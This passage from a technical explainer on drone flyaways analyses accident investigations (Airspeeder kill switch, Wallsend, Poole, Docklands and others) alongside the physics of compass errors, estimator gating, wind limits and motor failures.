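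Alauda preferred freezing the throttle to cutting the power, which would have sent the aircraft down out of control. Freezing the throttle kept the aircraft stable and gave the pilot a chance to recover the link. Under the company's procedure, the pilot was to announce the loss by radio while spotters moved people away. The pilot would then move closer or around obstacles, and order the kill switch used only if the signal did not return and the ground below was clear.

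The investigators replied that the aircraft could continue flying with nobody in control, so the design was not fail-safe. They noted that Alauda had not based the choice on any quantitative safety assessment. They thought cutting the power automatically as soon as the link failed would have been safer, because the aircraft would have fallen inside the area the organisers kept clear of people.

The safety case that Alauda sent to the CAA was also misleading on this point. It stated that without pilot input the aircraft would gradually lose height and crash-land, but omitted that this would happen only when the battery ran down, after up to eight minutes of flight.

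#### Why the kill switch did not stop it

The kill switch had its own battery and a separate radio, which used 433 MHz instead of the main link's 915 MHz. Alauda presented this separation as a safeguard against a failure of the main link. The kill switch controlled a relay on the aircraft, an electrically operated switch that connected power to the flight controller. If the relay opened, the flight controller would lose power, the speed controllers would receive no commands and the motors would stop.

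The relay was "normally closed", which means it lets current through when it has no power. The kill switch could therefore stop the motors only if it was working, received the radio command and opened the relay. If the switch's battery died or a wire came loose, the motors kept running.

Alauda chose this arrangement so that a fault in the kill switch would not bring down a working aircraft. The AAIB answered that such a fault would be a latent failure, apparent only in an emergency, when the crew needed the switch. With a "normally open" relay, losing the kill switch would have cut the power immediately and the aircraft would have fallen. The investigators thought this was more acceptable over a cleared display area than letting such a large aircraft fly away.

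Their argument is strong for this site, but it depends on the pilot staying within the agreed area and speed. The Airspeeder reached 25 m/s, more than twice its permitted 11 m/s, and parts of two passes were inside the safety buffer. If it had lost power at that speed and a height of 20 metres, it would have travelled about 50 metres before hitting the ground. The buffer was 45 metres wide, and the guests were another 30 metres beyond it. If the aircraft had lost power at the edge of the display area, it would have landed about 25 metres short of the guests, or closer if it was already inside the buffer. But the final pass was inside the display area, so an automatic cut-off would probably have worked when the link failed.

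A person had to operate the switch, and there was very little time to do it. If the aircraft was heading for the guests from the edge of the display area, even at the permitted speed, the crew would have had 2.1 seconds to keep it inside the buffer. In that time the pilot had to recognise the problem and alert a colleague, who then had to enter a command on the laptop.

The kill switch's radio link ran only from the ground to the aircraft, so the crew could not tell whether the aircraft was still receiving it. The AAIB records no reason for this choice. If the kill switch had failed before the main controls, a two-way link could have warned the crew, who could then have landed while those controls still worked.

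The crew tested the kill switch successfully before take-off, but only on the ground. Alauda had checked the strength of the main radio signal by carrying the control box, outside the aircraft, around the edge of the flying area. That check did not cover the kill switch or any shielding by the aluminium frame. The AAIB later recommended that the CAA require radio surveys from operators whose safety systems depend on a radio link.

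#### What remains unknown

The AAIB could not establish why the main link failed. The aircraft had no flight recorder, and the control receiver was in pieces, probably from the impact. The investigators thought the likely cause was either radio interference or a failure of the onboard control system.

In its own report, Alauda favoured a frequency conflict as the explanation, probably from incorrect radio settings. The transmitter was running at 10 milliwatts, a hundredth of the power used in Australia, and on a frequency that Britain did not allow for airborne use. Mobile phone networks and other devices could also have been using that frequency. Lower power makes interference more likely to swamp the signal, but doesn't prove that it did. The AAIB expected the range to be adequate even at 10 milliwatts.

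The evidence about the kill switch is also inconclusive. Its relay and one of its power leads had come off the circuit board. Either fault would have disabled the switch, but the investigators could not tell whether the parts came off before the crash. When they reattached both parts, the switch worked every time. It was poorly built, with loose jumper wires on a prototyping board, and both control circuits failed an inspection against an industry standard for electronic assembly.

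Interference at 915 MHz would not by itself explain a dead kill switch at 433 MHz. Either there were two separate faults, or something affected both circuits, which shared a box. Vibration and damage from the previous day's hard landing are both possible, but no direct evidence supports either.

In a report to the CAA seven weeks later, Alauda said the crew had deliberately not used the kill switch because the aircraft was over the crowd. The chief pilot later told investigators that it had happened differently, and the company could not establish where its earlier account came from.

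### How far an uncontrolled aircraft can go

The Airspeeder's small battery limited the danger, because it could fly for no more than eight minutes. The furthest that an aircraft can get under its own power is roughly:

distance = speed × remaining flight time

Even at its advertised top speed of 80 km/h, the Airspeeder could have covered only about 11 km on a full battery. Wind can increase or reduce this distance.

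A 25 kg experimental aeroplane that flew away in Latvia on 2 May 2020 could travel much farther. According to the AAIB, it could fly at about 70 km/h and had enough fuel for 90 hours, which gave it a theoretical range of 6,300 km in still air. The authorities closed the airspace around Riga's international airport during the search. The aeroplane's position was last confirmed 8 hours 20 minutes after take-off, and searchers found it in a tree in a forest on 15 May. The AAIB mentions the case only briefly and does not say whether a lost link caused it. Whatever the cause, waiting for an aircraft like this to run out of fuel is much worse than waiting for a camera drone's battery to run down.

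On 26 May 2026, a 4 kg model aircraft lost its radio link at a flying club in a remote part of Derbyshire and stopped responding to its controls. It flew away, and nobody had found it when the AAIB published its entry in July. The entry does not include the receiver's settings for a lost signal. Many receivers let the owner preset the control positions for when the signal is lost, so even a model without an autopilot can close its throttle and come down sooner.

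The PX4 autopilot can limit total flight time, after which the aircraft automatically heads home. The limit is off by default, and it does not help an aircraft that cannot find its way back.

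## How can a drone fly away while its radio link still works?

A drone can receive every command and still fly away if its autopilot has the wrong heading or position. If the autopilot keeps using the bad data, it tilts the drone the wrong way and can drive it off at full speed. If it discards the data, it can no longer hold position, and the drone drifts with the wind until somebody steers it by hand. At Wallsend, nobody steered the drone by hand, although the radio worked throughout.

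### What a wrong heading does to position hold

If the autopilot has the wrong heading, every correction it makes is off by the same angle. Suppose a drone faces north but its compass indicates east, and a gust has pushed it east of its target. To move the drone west, the autopilot tilts it backwards, which would work if the nose pointed east. Because the nose points north, the drone moves south instead. The next correction is also off by 90 degrees, so the drone curves around the target instead of returning to it.

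A short calculation gives the size of error that makes this dangerous. Treat the drone's position, measured from its target, as a single complex number x, with east as the real part and north as the imaginary part. Multiplying by e^(id) rotates a complex number through the angle d, so a heading error of d gives

x″ = −e^(id) (k_v x′ + k_p x)

where x′ is the velocity and x″ the acceleration. The constant k_p sets how hard the autopilot pushes the drone back towards the target, and k_v how hard it brakes. With no heading error, this is the equation of a damped spring, and the drone settles on the target.

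At the limit of stability, the drone neither closes in nor moves away but circles at a constant radius r, so x = re^(iωt), where ω is its rate of turning. Substituting this into the equation gives

ω² = e^(id) (k_p + i k_v ω)

The left side is a positive real number, so the rotation d must exactly cancel the angle of the bracket on the right. That happens when

|d| = arctan(k_v ω / k_p), with ω⁴ = k_p² + k_v² ω²

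Engineers call this angle the loop's phase margin. It measures how far the loop's corrections can lag or rotate before they amplify the motion they are meant to damp. Each degree of heading error reduces the margin by one degree. When a drone is circling its target, the error rotates the push towards the target so that it points partly along the direction of travel and adds speed. The error also rotates the braking, which then removes less speed.

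The limit depends on the damping ratio, k_v / (2√k_p), which describes how strongly the drone brakes as it returns. At 0.7, a common choice that gives a quick return with little overshoot, the loop goes unstable at about 65 degrees. At 0.5 the limit is about 52 degrees, and at 1.0 about 76. Solving the equation for a damping ratio of 0.7 gives these results:

| Heading error | What the drone does after a gust |
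|---|---|
| 0° | Returns to the target |
| 30° | Returns almost as quickly, along a curve |
| 60° | Spirals inwards, each circle about a third smaller than the last |
| 65° | Keeps circling at the same radius |
| 75° | Spirals outwards, each circle more than twice as large as the last |
| 90° | Spirals outwards, each circle about nine times as large as the last |
| 180° | Accelerates away in a nearly straight line |

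The calculation leaves out delays and tilt limits. Motors and sensors take time to respond, which further reduces the phase margin, so a real drone becomes unstable at a smaller heading error. A tilt limit caps the acceleration, so the spiral cannot keep growing at these rates and the drone ends up flying at its top speed. The calculation also assumes a constant heading error, whereas in the accidents it often changed from second to second.

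Drone operators call the outward spiral "toilet bowling". *Compass calibration*, a guide from the autopilot maker Auterion, describes it as a sign of poor compass calibration that can lead to a flyaway. A guide from PX4, another autopilot, advises checking that the displayed heading is within 15 degrees of the true heading, which is well below the limit.

*Compass Errors*, a forum thread about a crashed ModalAI Sentinel drone, gives a higher limit of 90 degrees. In the first post, briandaniels15 describes a logged heading that flipped by almost 180 degrees about two and a half minutes into the flight. The drone acknowledged a command to return but kept turning right, faster and faster, until it crashed. Alex Kushleyev replied that the spiral shrinks when the heading error is below 90 degrees and grows when it is above. In the equation, the limit approaches 90 degrees only with very strong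 braking, so Kushleyev's figure is too high for most drones.

A wrong heading estimate also affects how the drone responds to the sticks. In position hold, a stick typically sets a target speed, and the autopilot tilts the drone to close the gap between that speed and the measured one. If the heading estimate is off by more than 90 degrees, the tilt widens the gap whatever speed the pilot chooses, so the drone appears to ignore commands even though it receives them.

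A wrong position displaces the drone but does not destabilise it in the same way. If the satellite fix jumps ten metres to the east, the autopilot flies the drone ten metres west and holds it there, which may be far enough to hit a wall. In a letter in CHIRP's *Know your drone*, a navigation specialist warns that signals reflected off buildings can produce a misleading position even when the receiver picks up plenty of satellites.

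### Drones that flew off against the sticks

The Earth's magnetic field is weak, so nearby steel or electric currents can easily distort a compass reading, and bridges often have both. On 1 October 2019, a drone with eight motors took off from a road bridge over a railway at Stoke Gifford in Gloucestershire. According to the AAIB's *Aerialtronics Altura Zenith ATX8* (2020), its compass reading swung through about 60 degrees within a couple of seconds. The drone drifted west, then accelerated and lost height, although its log shows that it received the pilot's corrections. It crashed beside the tracks after 13 seconds, about 100 metres away.

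The operator returned the next day with a hand-held compass and found errors of up to 140 degrees over parts of the bridge where the railway's high-voltage wires ran underneath. This makes magnetic interference a convincing cause, but in the log, the drone's compass had settled on the correct heading just as the drone accelerated. The AAIB does not explain this timing. The estimator usually corrects its heading gradually, so its heading may still have been wrong from the earlier error.

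A similar accident happened in Amsterdam on 26 July 2022. The Dutch Safety Board's *Fly-away after loss of control, DJI Matrice 210 V2, PH-6RJ* (2023) describes a drone that took off from a bridge for a control check over the water. Its compass heading began to diverge from the heading given by its inertial sensors, and the drone stopped responding and hit a tree. DJI attributed the divergence to steel around the bridge and to power lines. The crew had not recalibrated the compass at the bridge. This was in line with the manual, which says to calibrate only when the drone prompts the user to. The drone had flown twice from other places that day without trouble, so a compass may fail at one site after working at others.

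On 15 January 2021, a DJI Inspire 2 flew into a hotel at Darling Harbour, Sydney. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *Loss of control and collision with terrain involving DJI Inspire 2* (2022), uses logs from both the drone and its controller. Strong magnetic interference affected the compass about a second after take-off. About seven seconds later, after travelling only about 5 metres, the drone pitched 24 degrees nose-down and began accelerating towards its maximum speed of 94 km/h. It shattered a window 330 metres from the take-off point, and flying glass slightly injured a guest. Even without its camera, the drone weighed 3.44 kg and had more than 1,100 joules of kinetic energy.

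Only the channel from the drone to the ground had failed, but the pilot's screen froze and went black as if the whole link were lost. The drone received stick commands until the end, so its lost-link failsafe never triggered. The failsafe would not have worked without a compass anyway.

DJI told the investigators that the pilot could have regained control by switching to attitude mode, which does not use the compass. The drone did not switch by itself because its software required both compass interference and an unavailable vision system, and the vision system was still available. DJI's 2025 manual for the Matrice 4 series describes the same kind of combined condition, although newer drones may handle a bad compass better in other ways.

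The pilot had perhaps 15 to 20 seconds to think of switching to attitude mode, which the company's flyaway procedure did not mention. The procedure was to try to regain control or start return-to-home and, if that failed, to stop the motors. The ATSB criticised the pilot for not following it, but found that return-to-home could not have worked and that the drone might not have acted on a motor-stop command. DJI later added guidance on attitude mode to several manuals.

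### How an autopilot rejects a bad sensor

The state estimator is supposed to catch errors like these by checking each new reading against its own prediction. Engineers call the difference the innovation. The estimator rejects the reading if the innovation is larger than ordinary errors would explain:

test ratio = |measurement − prediction| / (gate × expected error)

The estimator rejects a reading when its ratio is above 1. The gate is a number of standard deviations, which the owner can change. Suppose the gate is 3, and the standard deviation is 1 metre for the predicted position and 0.5 metres for the satellite fix. Together these give √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.1 metres, so the estimator rejects a fix more than about 3.4 metres from the prediction. According to ArduPilot, a smaller gate makes the software more likely to reject good readings, and a larger one makes it more likely to accept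 bad ones.

The test is good at catching a sudden jump in one sensor, but it does not always show whether the sensor or the prediction is wrong. If a faulty compass puts the heading 60 degrees out and the drone accelerates at 2 m/s² for two seconds, it moves 4 metres, but the estimator predicts a 4-metre move in a direction 60 degrees away. The prediction is then 4 metres from the drone's true position, so with a limit of 3.4 metres the estimator would reject a correct satellite fix.

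This disagreement does not arise in a still hover, because there is no acceleration to predict in the wrong direction. A bad heading can therefore go unnoticed until the drone starts to move, when the disagreement can reveal it. PX4 also runs a set of small estimators that work out the heading without the compass, using inertial data and the speed measured by satellite positioning. If the drone loses its navigation after take-off and the compass heading appears to be the cause, the main estimator resets to this backup heading and stops using the compass. Redundant sensors also give the software more readings to compare.

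Designers also have to decide how the estimator responds when a sensor keeps failing the test. According to ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, the estimator usually ignores conflicting satellite fixes for about seven seconds, then resets its position to match them. PX4 also resets by default if it has no other source of horizontal position. Another PX4 setting, meant for flights that may lose satellite reception indefinitely, avoids the reset while another source of position or speed is available. A reset helps if the inertial estimate has drifted, but is harmful if reflected or deliberately faked signals have made the satellite position wrong.

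The estimator can also reject a working compass. In the Sentinel thread, Kushleyev suggested that the drone's gyroscopes had cooled quickly after take-off and started to drift faster than the software allowed for. The compass reading would then differ from the estimator's prediction, and the software would treat the compass as faulty. Kushleyev called this an educated guess, and nobody in the thread supplied a log that could test it. Another user, probably describing the same crash, recalled a November flight at roughly −1 to 4 °C, which is consistent with the idea but only weak evidence for it.

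The autopilot cannot calculate how far to move if the estimator rejects the satellite position for long, or which way to tilt if the estimator rejects the compass. Many drones therefore switch to attitude mode, which stops the autopilot from steering the wrong way but lets the drone drift.

ArduPilot's failsafe monitors three scores, for compass, position and speed, each running from 0 (trustworthy) to 1 (untrustworthy). If two of them stay above a threshold for a second during a flight that depends on satellite positioning, the drone starts to land by default, and the pilot can steer it on the way down. In ArduPilot's example, a drone with a threshold of 0.8 began landing soon after something, probably a radio tower, corrupted its satellite data. A higher threshold lets a drone fly further away before the failsafe reacts, while a threshold of 0.6 could trigger a landing during a sharp but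 harmless manoeuvre.

### Wallsend: 75 seconds without a stick input

On 13 December 2019, a pilot and an observer were surveying a construction site at Wallsend with a DJI M600 Pro, a six-motor drone that weighed 12.8 kg with its camera. They had completed three flights that day without incident. The last flight was also automatic, and the drone was planned to climb to 400 feet above sea level and follow a route around the site. The wind was from the west-south-west at about 13 knots (24 km/h).

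When the drone was about 65 feet (20 metres) above the ground, the controller displayed a "GPS-compass error". The heading the drone derived from satellite data no longer matched its compass, so the autopilot abandoned the route and switched to attitude mode. The drone stopped climbing and moved east-north-east at about 13 knots, matching the wind's speed and direction.

The change took both people by surprise. After the error, the pilot made no stick input but pressed return-to-home several times. That function needed the heading that the drone had just lost. In the ten seconds before they lost sight of it, the drone drifted about 65 metres and passed behind a line of trees. It crossed a large industrial area towards a housing estate 300 metres from the take-off point. The drone held its altitude, but the ground rose beneath it, and 75 seconds after the error it hit the roof of a house and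 fell into the back garden, where nobody was present.

Both people were qualified pilots. Their training in 2018 had covered attitude mode and flyaways, and they had taken an extra voluntary day with more flying in that mode. Their company's manual told them to announce the mode change, try to hold a hover and, if they had control, fly the drone back. But since their training, they had mostly flown automatic routes and had not practised emergencies.

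A few weeks earlier, the same pilot had safely landed the drone after a satellite problem put it into attitude mode, but that time the pilot was already steering with the sticks. At Wallsend, the pilot had about ten seconds to notice that the automatic flight had ended, understand what had replaced it and begin flying by hand. The two events are not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that the pilot could fly in attitude mode and that the sudden handover was the difficulty.

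DJI blamed magnetic interference, but nobody found its source. The crew launched another drone to search for the first and landed it immediately when its controller showed a signal-interference error. The AAIB took this as a sign that the same interference had affected both aircraft. This is plausible but not certain, because the error does not show that the second drone's compass was affected.

The choice of failsafe also mattered. A drone set to land when it lost its heading, descending at 1 m/s, would have drifted roughly 130 metres and reached the ground in about 20 seconds. It would have stopped well short of the houses but landed blind in or near an industrial area.

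### Rugby, Sampson House and Blacksburg

On 25 November 2021, a pilot lost a Phantom 4 Pro while documenting a construction site near a railway in Rugby, in the English Midlands. The pilot had no observer. According to the AAIB's *DJI Phantom 4 Pro* (2022), two messages appeared almost immediately after take-off. One was a notice that the drone had limited its propulsion to protect the battery, and the other read "magnetic field interference. exit p-gps mode". When the pilot looked up from reading them, the drone was no longer in sight. The sun was low, and the drone's video did not show enough to locate it.

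The pilot tried return-to-home, which was unavailable because the drone had lost its heading. The radio link then failed, which would normally have sent the drone home. Instead, it drifted 630 metres over a built-up area and landed undamaged in a tree. Unlike the Wallsend pilot, the Rugby pilot was already flying by hand and kept trying to regain control, but could not steer the drone because it was out of sight. In the same 13-knot wind, the drone would have drifted more than 30 metres during five seconds of looking at the screen.

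The AAIB's *DJI Inspire 2* (2020) describes an accident at Sampson House, a construction site beside the Thames in central London. On 8 February 2020, after five normal flights with an Inspire 2, the pilot moved the take-off point to keep clear of a crane. The new home point looked correct on the controller, but the log later showed it outside the site. The drone became erratic during the first control checks. The pilot, who had more than 1,000 flying hours, reacted at once, trying first to land it and then to climb and steer it towards the river. It hit a concrete structure and fell inside the closed-off area.

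The AAIB, relying on the pilot's report, thought the wrong home point was a likely cause, combined with poor satellite and compass signals. A wrong home point alone should not make a hand-flown drone erratic, because the autopilot uses that point mainly to fly the drone back. It seems more likely that the same bad position data caused both the wrong home point and the erratic flight. The pilot could not regain control, but the crash put nobody at risk because the company had cleared the site and posted staff outside it.

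On 14 August 2018 in Blacksburg, Virginia, a university pilot was demonstrating a Phantom 4 to six students standing less than 10 feet (3 metres) away. The drone would not land on a plastic picnic table, although no sensor had failed. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the automatic landing feature had not recognised the table as a suitable surface, probably because of reflections. The pilot could have overridden the feature by holding the throttle stick fully back for two seconds, but never held it there for more than half a second.

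Instead, the pilot moved both sticks down and inwards, believing that this would stop the motors. On a Phantom 4, that command stops them only on the ground. In the air, it turns the drone right, pitches it back and banks it left. The pilot tried it at least four times in 70 seconds, and each time the drone flew off to the side. The pilot finally decided to crash it. The drone struck the ground and then a student, whose legs needed nine stitches.

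The NTSB classed the event as a loss of control in flight, but the log shows that the drone responded normally to the sticks. The pilot had logged only eight minutes on this type of drone, plus about two hours as a hobbyist. On a flight earlier that day, a colleague had caught the drone by hand and the same stick movement had shut it down, which probably strengthened the pilot's mistaken belief that the movement would always stop the motors. Stopping them in flight required pulling one stick down and to the right while pressing the return-to-home button.

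### Why pilots fail to recover

Pilots in these cases often tried an automatic function first, and at Wallsend and Rugby they chose return-to-home. This is usually the right response when a pilot is unsure what is happening, but a compass fault disables the function, and neither drone's message stated this plainly. "Exit P-GPS mode" is an instruction to fly by hand, but only a pilot who already knows the mode names will understand it quickly.

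Messages can mislead pilots more directly. A police drone was flying over Poole, on the south coast of England, in wind above the manufacturer's limit when its controller displayed the message "fly with caution". The AAIB report that CHIRP reprints concluded that the message should have told the pilot to land as soon as possible. Another warning did include those words, but the pilot missed them, perhaps because they disappeared too soon. The investigators recommended that DJI add an audible alert to safety messages so that pilots could keep watching the drone. An alert might have helped at Rugby, but only if the sound told the pilot what to do. Otherwise the pilot would still have looked down to find out.

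A pilot who loses sight of the drone loses most of the remaining options. The sticks work relative to the drone's nose, so a pilot who misjudges where the nose is pointing steers in the wrong direction, much as an autopilot does with a bad compass. Human reaction time makes this worse. Distance also makes the drone's heading harder to judge, well before the drone disappears. At 500 metres, the Matrice 210 that the police flew at Poole looks as small as a mark of about 0.4 by 0.3 millimetres on a page at reading distance. The British regulator's guidance normally accepted 500 metres as within sight if the pilot could still see the drone.

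The investigators recommended changing that guidance to say that pilots should be able to show they can land safely from whatever distance they fly, after losing position hold and without video or data from the drone. This is a better test than visibility because it measures the skill the pilot will need. The police force now trains its pilots to recover a drone manually from 500 metres.

The recommendation after Wallsend also concerned practice. At the time, commercial operators in Britain had to renew their permission each year, and each pilot had to have flown at least two hours in the previous three months, but all of that flying could be automatic. In June 2020 the AAIB recommended that the CAA require operators' manuals to include routine emergency practice and to specify how pilots would stay competent at flying by hand.

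The CAA accepted the recommendation but issued advice rather than an outright requirement. According to its *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* (2020), it published a safety notice that "strongly recommends" regular practice in identifying emergencies and flying in the fallback modes. The notice also told operators that their manuals would need to include schedules for practising emergencies. The CAA told its inspectors to check for these schedules in applications and renewals, which gave commercial operators, at least, a reason to follow the advice. The AAIB's *DJI M600 PRO Wallsend, Tyne and Wear 13 Dec 2019 Accident* records the response as adequate and the recommendation as closed. The drone's operator also gave its pilots refresher training in attitude mode.

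Later evidence supports the concern about people, but it does not show whether the notice worked. The CAA's *You Have Control* (2023), a safety article for drone pilots, attributes more than 30% of the loss-of-control events reported in 2021 to human error, the most commonly reported factor. Human error includes mistakes such as fitting a propeller badly, so failures to take manual control must account for a smaller share. The article advises pilots to practise flying back to the launch point without assistance, especially if they usually fly automatic routes.

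It also describes a pilot who had flown only two hours in the previous 90 days and did not recognise a warning icon on the screen. The pilot tapped the icon three times within three seconds to clear it, which activated the emergency motor stop. In another case, a drone hit a bridge. A less experienced crew member had noticed odd compass readings on the previous flight but did not mention them at the handover. The pilot said the readings would have been reason enough to ground the drone.

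An operator can steer a drone to a safer place even after its automatic functions fail. On 26 November 2024, a DJI Mavic 3 Enterprise on an automatic mapping flight at Elmbridge, Surrey, began behaving erratically and did not respond to a return command. According to the AAIB's brief entry, reproduced in CHIRP's *Highways England Report*, somebody guided the drone over a field, where it came down. The entry gives no cause.

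## When do wind, batteries and broken parts take control away?

A drone can have a working radio link and an accurate position and still go the wrong way if its propellers cannot produce enough force. Control authority is the force a vehicle still has available for steering. A drone uses part of its thrust to stay up, and only the rest can push against the wind or correct a tilt. Strong wind uses up this spare thrust, and a failing battery, a dead motor or a folded arm reduces how much there is.

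### How much force is left for steering

When a multirotor tilts by an angle θ, it keeps its height only if the upward part of its thrust T still equals its weight mg. The rest pushes it sideways:

T cos θ = mg

sideways force = T sin θ = mg tan θ

| Tilt | Thrust needed to keep height | Sideways force |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 1.04 × weight | 0.27 × weight |
| 25° | 1.10 × weight | 0.47 × weight |
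| 45° | 1.41 × weight | 1.00 × weight |
| 53° | 1.66 × weight | 1.33 × weight |
| 60° | 2.00 × weight | 1.73 × weight |

A drone whose motors can lift at most twice its weight starts to sink if it tilts past 60 degrees. Autopilots normally limit tilt to well below that angle, because the motors also need spare thrust for the constant small corrections that keep the drone balanced.

In steady flight the sideways force balances air resistance, which grows with the square of the airspeed. The top speed is therefore roughly proportional to √(tan θ). This is speed through the air, and wind moves the air itself. If the wind speed w is greater than the drone's top airspeed v, the drone can fly flat out into the wind and still move backwards at

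drift = w − v

A drone with a top airspeed of 10 m/s, flying straight into a 14 m/s wind, drifts backward at 4 m/s, or 1.2 km in five minutes. Neither full stick nor return-to-home can stop the drift, because neither can raise the drone's top airspeed. By flying partly across the wind, the pilot can still bend the drone's track up to 46 degrees to either side of straight downwind, perhaps enough to reach a park instead of a road. Descending often helps too, since wind is usually weaker near the ground.

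### Poole: a speed limit nobody knew about

The police drone that drifted away over Poole on 19 November 2020 lost part of its top speed less than half a minute after take-off. The AAIB's *DJI Matrice M210 Version 1* (2022) reconstructs the flight from the drone's log. The forecast wind at 400 feet was 39 km/h, just under the manufacturer's limit of 43 km/h, and the target was 500 metres away, roughly downwind. Even at its normal top speed of about 58 km/h, the drone would have needed about 95 seconds to fly back against that wind, compared with 19 seconds to get there.

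One of the two batteries disconnected 24 seconds after take-off, probably because the pilot had not pushed it fully into place. The drone registered a fall in its total charge from 97% to 48% and limited its tilt to about 15 degrees instead of 25. The user manual did not mention this restriction, and neither the pilot nor the police force knew about it. DJI told the investigators that the restriction was for safety, but could not give them the exact tilt limit or the charge level that triggers it.

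Limiting the tilt saves a little of the remaining battery, since the drone needs less thrust to keep its height, but it also reduces the sideways force by 43%. By the square-root rule, the top speed would fall from 58 to about 44 km/h. The wind blew mostly at 40 to 56 km/h and peaked at 63 km/h.

At one moment in the log, with no stick input, the drone was leaning 13 degrees into a 53 km/h wind and drifting backwards at 11 km/h. Its airspeed was therefore about 42 km/h, close to the 41 km/h the rule predicts. The agreement is partly circular because the drone has no wind sensor and estimates the wind from its tilt and motor speeds.

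The pilot had little chance of working this out. The controller displayed the same advice to fly with caution when the calculated wind reached 36 km/h and when it passed the 43 km/h limit. It did not display the wind speed or the total charge. The disconnected battery's reading froze at 97% while the other battery drained unusually fast.

Seven minutes into the flight, the drone was 633 metres away when it entered return-to-home, but it kept drifting. The pilot then tried sport mode, as the force's emergency procedure suggested, expecting a top speed of 82 km/h. With two cameras fitted, the top speed was actually 65 km/h, and the hidden tilt limit still applied in sport mode. Changing mode also cancelled the return-to-home. The radio link failed at 806 metres, and about a minute and a half later the low battery triggered an automatic landing. The drone hit the wall of a house and came to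 rest on a first-floor balcony.

According to the AAIB, the drone would not have drifted away if it had been able to reach the 61 km/h listed on the manufacturer's website. The disconnected battery therefore mattered at least as much as the wind. The investigators recommended that DJI's manual describe the tilt limit and its effect on speed.

### Docklands: 427 drones in the harbour

On 14 July 2023, wind brought down most of the 500 drones in a show at Docklands in Melbourne. The ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* reports that the quadcopters weighed 725 g each and had a wind limit of 8 m/s (29 km/h). In the 40 minutes before launch, the crew measured winds of 5.5 to 7 m/s at ground level, apart from a momentary gust of 15 m/s. The lead pilot pointed out that nobody had measured the wind at show height. The copilot, who was also the company's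 chief pilot, thought conditions were suitable, and they launched at 6.30 pm.

The wind exceeded the limit within ten seconds of the first reading from the airborne drones. It then rose to more than twice the limit as the drones climbed towards the show area over the water. They were designed to fly as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another, so even a small drift could cause a collision. Fifteen seconds after the first take-offs, 45 drones were out of position. Within 30 seconds of the swarm starting to move over the harbour, more than half showed errors.

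The lead pilot ordered the swarm to hold position, but the drones no longer had enough power to do so. Flight logs recorded motors at full power and tilts of up to 53 degrees. At that angle, a drone needs thrust equal to 1.66 times its weight to stay at the same height. The manufacturer concluded that the motors could not provide enough lift. Most of the drones sank towards the water while the control software still listed them as holding position. The software lost contact with almost 400 of them in 20 seconds. In total, 427 went into the harbour, and divers recovered 236.

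The logs came only from drones that had stayed dry, so the explanation for the others is partly inference. The inference is safe because the screen recording shows the excessive wind, and up to 397 drones at once reported being too far from their targets.

The control screen showed the drones' own wind estimate in the top right corner throughout. A software update had added it a few months earlier, but neither pilot knew it was there, and it gave no alert when the wind passed the limit. The lead pilot told the ATSB, in hindsight, that they would probably have stopped the show if they had seen it. The wind was already over the limit before the swarm left the launch area, so there was a chance to act while the drones were still above their take-off grid.

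The wind also made the safety distances too short. The crew had left 47 to 54 metres between the programmed boundary and a public jetty, although the company's table required 70 metres for drones at 400 feet. The investigators calculated that a drone at the show's maximum height, in twice the permitted wind, would have needed more than 100 metres. The operator now sends up a single drone to measure the wind before a show. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add an active wind alert, which the company said was technically possible.

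### Batteries that report the wrong charge

A drone's low-battery failsafe depends on the charge its batteries report, so a false reading can disable the safeguard without anyone noticing. On 20 October 2018, a Matrice 210 drone was hovering 260 feet (79 metres) above its take-off point in Piccadilly Gardens, Manchester. The controller showed 12 minutes and 9 seconds of flight time remaining when the drone dropped and slewed sideways. It hit nobody. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found that one battery had been reporting too high a charge.

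At Garstang in Lancashire in 2022, a drone lost battery power and struck a bystander. Because the power loss remains unexplained, the only precaution the case clearly supports is keeping people out from under the flight path.

### Why a quadcopter needs all four rotors

A quadcopter has just enough motors to control its height and its three kinds of rotation: pitch (nose up or down), roll (leaning to one side) and yaw (turning like a compass needle). Imagine one with propellers at the front, back, left and right, producing thrusts F, B, L and R. Air resistance on each propeller twists the body in the opposite direction to the propeller's spin. The front and back propellers therefore spin one way and the left and right ones the other, so that the twists cancel. The motors control four quantities:

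lift = F + B + L + R

pitching effect ∝ F − B

rolling effect ∝ L − R

yawing effect ∝ (F + B) − (L + R)

If a quadcopter's front motor stops, the drone can avoid pitching over only if the back motor produces no thrust either. The left and right propellers must then carry the whole weight. They spin in the same direction, so nothing cancels their torque and the body starts to rotate. Three motors cannot control thrust, roll, pitch and yaw independently. Yaw is the one a drone can best do without, so specialised controllers give it up and keep the drone flying while it spins.

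To stay up after losing one motor, a quadcopter needs each of the two motors doing the lifting to produce half its weight, twice their share in a normal hover. If its four motors together can lift less than twice its weight, it cannot stay up this way. A drone with a conventional autopilot usually tips over before this limit matters, because the thrust opposite the dead motor is suddenly unbalanced. For a hovering drone with 40 cm arms and its mass spread over about half that distance, the imbalance would turn it on its side in less than 0.4 seconds if nothing corrected it. Drones with six or eight motors have some to spare.

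### Rain in the motor controllers

Any fault that stops a propeller can cause a loss of control, including one in the electronics that drive the motor. On 16 March 2019, a Matrice 210 was filming an athletics event at Temple Newsam in Leeds when the rain grew heavier. The pilot turned it back and saw it wobble. As it neared the landing site, it flipped over and fell about 3 metres, according to the AAIB. Nobody was hurt, but earlier in the flight the drone had flown near and above people at up to about 30 metres. It weighed 4.97 kg, so a fall from 30 metres would have released about 1,460 joules, ten times the energy of the actual fall.

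The investigators traced the accident to one motor's electronic speed controller. They also found moisture on a second speed controller, though Unmanned Airspace, quoting the AAIB, reports that they could not establish whether it contributed. The speed controllers sit below the motors in a chamber that was mostly sealed. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the attachment holes and the seam beside the antenna case were unsealed, and that DJI said it was working on a seal.

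Other accidents with the same model add to the evidence that water can cause failures. One Matrice 210 hovered in light drizzle for about five minutes and then fell vertically into an empty field on its way back (AAIB, 2020). DJI analysed the data and found that a speed controller had failed, probably because water had got in. On 3 March 2019, a police Matrice 210 lost a motor during a training flight in Leicester, after climbing to 90 metres in the rain. According to the AAIB, the pilot had known that rain was forecast but considered the conditions suitable because of the drone's IP43 rating. That rating covers spraying water in a standard test, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular drone's seals are still good.

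### Arms that fold in flight

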